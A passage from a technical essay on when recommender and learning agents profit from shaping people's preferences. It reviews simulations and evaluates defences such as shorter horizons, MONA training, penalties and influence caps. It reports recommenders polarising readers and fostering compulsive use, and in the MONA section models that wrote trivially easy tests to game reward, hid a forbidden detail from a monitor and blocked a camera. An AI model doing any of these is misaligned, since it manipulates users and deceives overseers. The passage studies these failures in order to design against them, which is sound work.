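In a 30-step session, polarising this reader is worthwhile for the recommender if p is above about 1.026. At γ = 0.999, the recommender is far more patient than any threshold in the table requires, so the session length determines whether polarising is worthwhile.

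Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude rule that picks sources at random for the first ten steps and then keeps to whichever has earned the most clicks. The rule earned about as much as the trained recommender. They conclude that policies can do equally well without exploiting polarisation, and find it all the more worrying that training repeatedly produced the harmful policy.

But the crude rule also polarises people, though by accident. About a third of its first ten articles come from the opposing side. At p = 1.1 it would get about 13.3 clicks from the strong-left reader, if it identified her favourite source correctly. A recommender that spent eight steps learning her views, seven polarising her and fifteen exploiting the result would get about 14. One that spent the same eight steps learning her views and then showed only left-wing articles would get about 10.8. On these assumptions,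 deliberate polarisation adds about 3 clicks, but a comparison with the crude rule shows a gain of only about 0.7.

### Shaping at a discount factor of zero

Krueger and colleagues published all the numbers needed to calculate the threshold for their prisoner's dilemma, which is γ* = 0.5. Yet agents with γ = 0 could learn to cooperate once an outer training loop was added, and experiments with two kinds of loop suggest why.

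One outer loop adjusted the agents to maximise their total reward over the last T rounds. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. The finite-horizon calculation gives the same threshold, because an agent that counts only one round loses half a point by cooperating, while one that counts two gains half a point. This is the closest match between a calculated threshold and a trained system in these studies.

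But population-based training, the loop that copied the best performers, produced some cooperation even when it judged agents on a single round. Counting more rounds can't explain that. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop was picking up a correlation between an agent's present and past behaviour. Agents that are cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so on average they look successful. An agent that starts to defect gains half a point in that round, so the loop copies it. But from the next round on, it scores −½ because it is defecting against its own earlier defection, while steady cooperators score 0.

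The same correlation can mislead an agent without any outer loop. In *Q-learning*, an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. If the previous move were equally likely to be either one, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating. But an agent that usually repeats its previous move mostly defects after defecting, which earns −½, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. In 10 of 30 runs with γ = 0, the two estimates stayed almost equal and the agent cooperated most of the time. Some runs of 50,000 steps showed the same behaviour, so it wasn't limited to early learning. It depended on a particular starting point, which included one artificial memory of having defected. Without that, the agents always learned to defect.

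These agents made an investment that was worthless under their own objective. The formula assumes that an agent responds to the effects of its actions. An agent that responds to what is merely correlated with its actions can shape preferences at a discount factor well below γ*.

Krueger and colleagues ran a similar test on a system that only makes predictions. It guesses two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. If its guess for one of them is above 0.5, the other number stops varying in the next step. Guessing just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the other number's variance, σ², from the next expected loss. The formula for a gain that lasts one period gives γ* = 0.25/σ². Ordinary training passed this test too, but population-based training with large populations often failed it.

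They then built a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender predicts which article a reader will click and has no discount factor. Seeing an article always increases a reader's interest in its type, and readers visit more often if the top article interests them. The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, and compared ordinary training with a version that copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps.

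Copying made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests change faster and further, and the mix of readers change faster. After a few hundred steps, the site usually had only one type of reader left. The formula would predict the direction of these effects if selection every ten steps rewards changes that make later predictions easier. But the results don't include a separate figure for the cost of influence, so they don't give a threshold.

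Some of this shift would have happened anyway, because every recommendation in the simulation changes the reader. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, copying was associated with more change if they were right more than 60 per cent of the time, and with less change if they were less accurate. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. The results were similar at other speeds of change as long as the mix of readers could change faster than individual interests. The researchers suggest that if interests change too quickly, the recommender has to keep relearning them and selection is less effective.

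### A moderate discount factor

In a bachelor's thesis, *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pantea (2022) trained recommenders with γ = 0.5 and concluded that they behaved myopically. The simulated person has limited time for each session. The recommender shows two items at once and earns reward for the time she spends on the one she picks. Finishing an item uses up time, but a high-quality item gives some of it back, so a patient recommender should sometimes show higher-quality items that match her interests less well. Her interests also shift at random as she consumes items, and strong interests are more likely to grow.

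Pantea compared a random recommender with several learning algorithms. *FullSlateQ* learns a separate value for each of the 90 ordered pairs of items, while *SlateQ* learns a value for each item and combines them. The table gives the average reward per session for three speeds of preference change.

| Recommender | Fixed preferences | Slow change | Fast change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 424.2 | 421.3 | 420.1 |
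| FullSlateQ | 424.6 | 424.7 | 424.4 |
| SlateQ | 463.2 | 465.3 | 479.8 |

The average quality of the recommended items hardly differed between recommenders, ranging from 0.64 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pantea inferred from this that the recommenders were pursuing immediate reward.

The formula gives the same answer for γ = 0.5, by a wide margin. Raising an item's quality from 0.66 to 1 returns about 4 per cent more of the time spent on it, or 0.2 units for an item of average length. The person uses this extra time at the end of the session. A full session of 500 time units, with items about 5 units long, contains roughly 100 items or more, so at the start the extra reward is at least that many steps away. At γ = 0.5 its weight is less than 10⁻³⁰. Even at γ = 0.9 the weight would be only about 0.00003, and raising it above a third would require a discount factor near 0.99.

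A change in the person's interests would bring its gains sooner, but γ = 0.5 is still so low that even a permanent change is worthwhile only if the gain in each later step is larger than the entire cost.

FullSlateQ's results are weak evidence about patience, though. It did barely better than random recommendations, so it had hardly learned to match items to a person's present interests, which requires no patience. A recommender this weak would probably have failed to find a profitable long-term strategy at any discount factor. SlateQ's results are better evidence because it beat the random recommender by 9 to 14 per cent while quality stayed flat.

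SlateQ also earned more when preferences changed quickly, while the random recommender earned slightly less. SlateQ may have been moving people towards interests it could serve, either as a side effect or because some changes raised its reward within a step or two. Pantea instead attributes the result to valuing items separately, which makes learning easier. The thesis doesn't report how far interests moved under each recommender or give results for any other discount factor, though it recommends testing other values in future work. Repeating the runs at γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 would show whether the weight on future rewards made any difference.

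### Compulsive use without planning

In a more recent simulation, users formed harmful habits with a recommender that has no discount factor. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) models a social media user who is also a learning agent. Her behaviour is part habit and part planning, in proportions that differ between users. Brief use of the platform can turn into prolonged use, which has unpleasant after-effects.

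The recommender is a *multi-armed bandit*, an algorithm that keeps a running average of how well each option has done and doesn't plan ahead. It gains 1 point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses 1 when she rejects it. For each kind of user, Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps each. They classified a user as addicted if she chose short-term rewards too often compared with the best long-term policy. This classification isn't a medical diagnosis.

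Users of the engagement-maximising recommender mostly ended up addicted when most of the content was highly addictive, and gradually left the platform for healthier activities when most of it wasn't. Few users in either group settled into moderate use.

The study varies the user's reliance on habit, the addictiveness of the content and the speed at which the recommender adapts. It doesn't vary the recommender's horizon, the cost of influence or the persistence of its effects, so it can't test the threshold. Under the formula, a bandit has no reason to invest in a habit. But in this study users also accept the habit-building content immediately, so the recommender gives up nothing by showing it. The cost of influence is therefore zero or negative, which puts this case, like clickbait, outside the formula's usual range.

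### Unprofitable or undiscovered

If a trained agent doesn't shape preferences, shaping them may not have increased its reward, or training may have failed to find a policy that shapes them. Krueger and colleagues use three terms that help separate these explanations. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would increase the agent's reward. It is *revealed* if the learning algorithm would find that behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and experience. It is *pursued* if the agent actually behaves that way. The break-even formula concerns only whether an incentive is present.

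| Simulation | How the agent weighs the future | Shaping observed | Does the formula predict the direction? | γ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, patient recommender | γ = 0.99 | Strong shift to one region | Yes | Not separable from totals |
| Carroll and colleagues, myopic recommender | γ = 0 | Weaker shift | No, the shift looks like a side effect | Not separable from totals |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | γ = 0.999, 30 steps | All sample readers except the centrist | Yes | Depends on p |
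| Krueger and colleagues, no outer loop | γ = 0 | Almost none | Yes | 0.5 |
| Krueger and colleagues, outer loop counting T rounds | γ = 0 inside the loop | Only when T > 1 | Yes, if T is the horizon | 0.5 |
| Krueger and colleagues, Q-learning | γ = 0 | 10 of 30 runs | No | 0.5 |
| Pantea | γ = 0.5 | Not measured, quality flat | Yes, for quality | Not calculable |
| Livella and colleagues | No planning | Compulsive use | Not applicable | None |

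Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning for this reason. It stores a separate value for each action in each situation, and they note that it provably approaches the best policy. Deep Q-learning, which replaces the stored values with a neural network and is more common in industry, might have settled on a good policy without polarisation even if a better one with polarisation existed, so a negative result would have been ambiguous. Their positive result doesn't show that the larger systems used in industry would find the same strategy.

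They also propose a definition that researchers can use to test for shaping. An algorithm exploits its influence if it learns a different policy from the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Researchers can find that second policy by freezing the preferences in a simulation and training again. Right-wing articles that the recommender shows only to find out a reader's views would appear in both runs, while articles it shows to polarise her would appear only in the original run.

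Running this test at two discount factors would separate the possible explanations. For the strong-left reader with p = 1.1 and 30 steps, the break-even discount factor is about 0.885. Researchers could train the recommender at γ = 0.85 and γ = 0.95, each time with and without frozen preferences. If it polarises her only at 0.95, the result supports the formula. If it polarises her at neither, the recommender has failed to learn a strategy that earns more reward at 0.95, which researchers can confirm by computing the reward of a policy that shows a few right-wing articles first. If it polarises her at both, something other than patience is responsible, such as the correlation that misled the agents of Krueger and colleagues.

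## Change the horizon, the cost or the persistence so that shaping does not pay

To stop a recommender from gaining by changing tastes, a designer has to make V = −c + γg/(1 − γρ) negative by lowering the discount factor γ, raising the cost c or reducing the retention ρ. Two other defences, a limit on how far preferences may move and resistance from the person, do not change those quantities.

### Shorten the horizon

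In the music case with a permanent taste, any discount factor γ below 0.909 removes the incentive to shape that taste. But at γ = 0.9, the recommender also rejects every other investment that returns less than about 11 per cent a week.

A fixed horizon preserves more short-range planning than discounting does. With a horizon of 10 weeks and no discounting, the detour through Band B is worth −1 play, the same as at γ = 0.9. But suggesting an album that loses 5 plays this week and brings 1 extra play in each of the next seven weeks gains the recommender 2 plays under the fixed horizon and loses it 0.3 at γ = 0.9.

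A designer can also reset the relationship before the gains from building reliance exceed its cost, as with the 15-round sessions of Oberman's AI adviser. How short the sessions must be depends on how fast each message builds reliance. If messages work ten times as fast, at the same cost and with γ = 0.95, building reliance is worthwhile for the adviser even in a three-round session. The designer therefore has to base the session length on the most effective message available to the adviser.

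Oberman's reset returns the person's reliance to zero, but deleting an agent's records may not change the person. Suppose the music service wipes the recommender's memory every ten weeks, and the recommender then needs one week to rediscover that she likes Band C. It loses only a tenth of its gain. To remove the incentive, the service also has to stop counting plays after the wipe. Oberman adds that a reset can't restore skills a person has lost through disuse, and that it gives up memory and continuity that do real good.

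### Train one step at a time with a foresighted overseer

An agent that ignores the future can still act sensibly if someone else does the looking ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method of this kind, developed at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the agent maximises

immediate reward + approval,

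where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent gets no credit for rewards that arrive later.

In the music case, a week of Band B gets 10 fewer plays than a week of Band A, so the recommender chooses it only if the overseer's approval is more than 10 higher for Band B than for Band A. The overseer now decides whether the new taste is worth having.

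Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, none of which involved changing anyone's preferences. Both methods used the same rewards. In the first setting, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The model trained the ordinary way learned to write correct but very easy tests. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

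In the second setting, a model had to summarise an application without mentioning a forbidden detail, then make a decision from the summary. Under ordinary training, it learned to hide the detail in the summary's wording, and a monitor didn't notice. With MONA, it didn't learn to hide the detail, and it scored about as well as possible without it.

The third setting was a simple grid world, where an agent could earn extra reward by blocking a camera. A one-step agent never learned to do this, but agents with longer horizons did. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with large errors, an agent with some intermediate horizon performed well without blocking the camera.

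The method depends on the overseer judging a plan before seeing its results. In one test, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the cheating returned. An overseer who scored the week of Band B by the plays that followed would cause the same problem. A company that keeps whichever version of the agent has the best long-run results could also bring the incentive back, as in experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

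MONA doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded within one step, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer to win her approval. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues proposed it for systems much more capable than those of early 2025, and didn't recommend it for the systems available then.

### Penalise the change

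Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty P once, when the agent shapes a preference. Shaping stops being worthwhile if

P > γg/(1 − γρ) − c.

With a permanent taste, the penalty in the music case has to exceed 9 plays at γ = 0.95 and 89 at γ = 0.99. If a designer set a penalty of 20 plays at γ = 0.95 and later raised γ to 0.99, the incentive to shape the person's taste would return. If the taste fades, the required penalty is never more than g/(1 − ρ) − c, whatever the value of γ. At ρ = 0.95, that limit is 10 plays.

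A recurring penalty is much less sensitive to the horizon. Let p be the amount subtracted in the first period after shaping, and let it shrink as the new taste fades. The agent's gain is then g − p instead of g, so the penalty has to satisfy

p > g − c(1 − γρ)/γ.

| Discount factor γ | One-off penalty, ρ = 1 | One-off penalty, ρ = 0.95 | Weekly penalty, ρ = 1 | Weekly penalty, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
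| 0.95 | 9 | none needed | 0.47 | none needed |
| 0.98 | 39 | 4.2 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 89 | 6.6 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.999 | 989 | 9.6 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

A weekly penalty of 1 play cancels the whole gain, so it works at every discount factor and every level of retention.

The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues applies a penalty at each step. The penalty is proportional to the person's engagement with the item she chose minus the engagement that item would have had under a set of "safe" preferences. If an unshaped listener would play 12 songs a week by Band C and the shaped listener plays 21, the measured shift is 9, and a weight of one ninth makes the weekly penalty 1 play. In the paper's simulations, the long-horizon recommender scored 35 per cent worse than the myopic one on the paper's safety metric, and the myopic one scored 40 per cent worse than a recommender trained with the penalty.

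### Choose a baseline

The penalty depends on which preferences count as safe. Carroll and colleagues consider using a person's initial preferences, but call this choice very crude because people change anyway. Suppose a listener discovers Band C through a friend. Playing her Band C still counts as a shift of 9 from her initial taste. If the penalty's weight is above one ninth, the recommender would do better to keep playing Band A, even though she now prefers Band C.

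Their alternative is the path her preferences would follow if she saw random recommendations, which approximates having no recommender. Nobody observes this path for a person who uses the recommender, so a model has to predict it from past behaviour. If that behaviour comes from people whose tastes a recommender had already shaped, the model may predict that an unshaped listener would play 20 songs by Band C instead of 12. The measured shift then falls from 9 to 1, the weekly penalty falls to 0.11, and at γ = 0.95 the detour is again worth about 7 plays.

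Kanwal and Tran argue that the right baseline depends on the setting. Minimal intervention may suit some systems, while a human tutor may be a better standard for education. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful course, as with addiction.

An agent trained with a penalty may also learn to shape preferences in ways the measure misses. Something similar happened in the application task of the MONA experiments, where the model avoided the monitor's penalty but still used the forbidden detail. Carroll and colleagues' measure also penalises some harmless changes, because no list of safe changes is complete.

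### Make the change fade faster

Solving V = 0 for retention shows how quickly a new taste must fade. Shaping doesn't pay if

ρ < 1/γ − g/c.

At γ = 0.99, the detour in the music case stops increasing the agent's total discounted reward once retention falls below about 0.91 a week, a half-life of a little over seven weeks. If a designer could guarantee a retention of 0.9 or less, the detour wouldn't increase that reward at any discount factor, so the designer wouldn't need to know the agent's.

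It is much less clear how to achieve this. A recommender that profits from a taste for Band C will keep playing Band C, which may renew the taste every week. More varied recommendations could interrupt the renewal, as in Agarwal and Brown's model, where an item's share of a person's memory falls each time she chooses something else. But if the taste is otherwise permanent and the service varies the music in one week out of four, that week would have to remove 31 per cent of the taste to bring average retention down to 0.91. The variety would also reduce the number of plays and weaken tastes that the listener is glad to have.

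Breaks from the service are another possibility. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election, in which people who lost access to Facebook consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported better well-being. So a break can change attitudes, but people may have become less polarised only because they saw less news. We can't tell from this result how quickly a preference shaped by the platform fades. In the phone study by Allcott and colleagues, most of the reduction in use disappeared once the payments stopped, so the effect of a single break may also be short-lived.

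Making a taste fade faster can also fail to discourage shaping if the agent can revive the taste at little loss. If a refresher means giving up 5 plays instead of 10, retention has to fall to 0.8 before a very patient recommender stops gaining from upkeep.

### Limit the total influence

A designer can restrict the change itself, whatever the agent would earn from it. Kanwal and Tran propose two limits. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences under the agent and under a baseline policy. The first limit is a budget B for the total over the whole period, and the second is a maximum δ at every step:

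Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t.

If the week of Band B permanently raises the taste for Band C from 0.1 to 0.8, it uses 0.7 units of the budget every week, or 35.7 over the rest of the year. If the taste fades at ρ = 0.95, the total never exceeds 14. The budget therefore restricts lasting changes most.

The budget can also limit the agent's gain. A shift of 0.7 brings 1 extra play a week, so a budget of 7 allows 10 extra plays in total, which only makes up for the plays lost in the detour. But this removes the incentive only if the recommender can't make smaller shifts. Suppose it can give up 1 play to make a shift of 0.07, which permanently adds 0.1 plays a week. Over 100 weeks, that shift uses the same budget and brings in 10 plays for the 1 given up. The budget then keeps the shift small, but the recommender still gains by making it.

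Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control how fast preferences move, but their inequality limits the distance from the baseline at each moment. With δ = 0.1, an agent could move someone by 0.1 in a single step, but never further from the baseline. A speed limit of 0.1 a week would allow a shift of 0.7 after seven weeks.

Both limits compare expected preferences, so opposite changes can cancel out if a designer averages over many users. The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated polarised readers in both directions, which could leave the average unchanged. Applying the limits to each person separately would avoid this problem.

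Oberman proves that capping reliance doesn't remove the incentive to build it if the cap leaves room for one full reliance-building message, because that message has the same cost and gain as it would without the cap. At γ = 0.95, the adviser builds reliance for 64 rounds without a cap, and still does so for 10 rounds if a cap cuts off any reliance above 0.1. To make even the first message unprofitable, the cap would have to be about 0.005.

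The cap does protect the person's future choices. Oberman measures these by the value the person can still secure whatever the adviser says, and proves that a cap of ε̄ limits the loss of that value to ε̄/(1 − γ)². This limit can be loose. At γ = 0.9 and a cap of 5 per cent, it is 5 out of a possible 10.

A cap doesn't undo what has already happened either. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser always recommends a step that leaves the person permanently worse off, and she follows the advice 5 per cent of the time. After 50 rounds, there is a 92 per cent chance that she has taken the step. Like resets, caps restrict helpful influence too.

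### Rely on the person's foresight

People can resist by refusing what an algorithm offers, but refusing, like shaping, means accepting a loss now for a later gain. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who gets more value from one kind of content but spends longer on another, more tempting kind. The algorithm maximises the time she spends and infers her interests from what she accepts. She can decide whether to engage, but impulse determines how long she stays.

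If other users' behaviour leads the algorithm to favour a, she has to refuse a in order to get b. She loses the value of a once, r(a), and gains r(b) − r(a) in each later period. Putting these into the formula for a permanent change gives a break-even discount factor of r(a)/r(b), this time for the user. Her effective horizon must therefore be longer than

r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)).

If a is worth 8 to her and b is worth 10, she needs an effective horizon of more than 5 interactions. If a is worth 9.5, she needs more than 20. Below the threshold she accepts a every time, and the algorithm keeps showing it to her.

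Shirali also shows that a small costly signal, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can shorten the horizon she needs. The signal lets her reveal her interests while still accepting a some of the time. Let q be the time she spends on b as a fraction of the time she spends on a, and let k be the cost of the signal. If k is small enough, the threshold falls to

(r(b) − q × r(a) + k)/(r(b) − r(a)).

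With values of 8 and 10, q = 0.5 and k = 0.5, it falls from 5 to 3.25. At q = 0.1 it falls only to 4.85, so the signal helps least when a is far more tempting than b.

The model assumes that the user knows what each kind of content is worth to her and that her interests stay fixed during a session. It therefore concerns which content she gets. It applies to preference shaping only before the user's preferences change, because Bob has no reason to refuse the conspiracy theories once he believes them.

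A music listener who suspected an attempt to change her taste could resist by skipping Band B before her taste changed. If γ = 0.95 and the new taste would be permanent, the attempt is no longer worthwhile for the agent when it succeeds less than 53 per cent of the time. This defence is weakest for people who are impatient or don't notice the attempt.

### A worked assessment

Suppose a music service measures the effect of shaping listeners' preferences and finds a cost of 10 plays, a first-week gain of 1 play and a retention of 0.98 a week. The break-even discount factor is 10/(1 + 9.8), or about 0.926 a week. The recommender's discount factor is 0.99 a week, so it has an incentive to shape preferences, for a net gain of about 23 discounted plays.

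| Lever | Setting that removes the incentive | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | Below 0.926 | Rejects all investments returning less than 8% a week |
| Fixed horizon, no discounting | 12 weeks or fewer | Ignores everything later |
| One-off penalty | Above 23 plays | Has to exceed 89 if the taste is really permanent |
| Weekly penalty | Above 0.70 plays, and 1 is always enough | Requires an estimate of the unshaped taste |
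| Retention | Below 0.91 | No proven method |

The weekly penalty looks like the best choice if the service can estimate listeners' unshaped taste, for example from a random group who get only varied recommendations. Setting the penalty at 1 play a week also protects against errors in the measured retention. If the service can't estimate unshaped taste, the 12-week horizon is safer because it doesn't need that estimate. The horizon still depends on the measured cost and gain, so the service should choose a shorter one if those are uncertain.

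Now suppose the same numbers apply to a piano app whose pupil has asked for help to enjoy practising. The app loses 10 units of reward in the reluctant first week, then gains 1 a week from her growing enjoyment. The weekly penalty and the 12-week horizon would each block the lessons.

The app's designer could instead measure the change against what a good human teacher would achieve, following Kanwal and Tran's suggestion. If a teacher would also raise the pupil's enjoyment of practice from 0.1 to 0.8, the app incurs no penalty for doing so. It would still incur one for making her want to collect its badges, if a teacher wouldn't encourage that.

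A less patient app might not teach her at all. At γ = 0.9 and with retention of 0.98, the lessons leave the app about 2.4 units worse off, so the designer would have to add a one-off bonus larger than that to make teaching worthwhile. With MONA, the overseer could give that bonus as approval.
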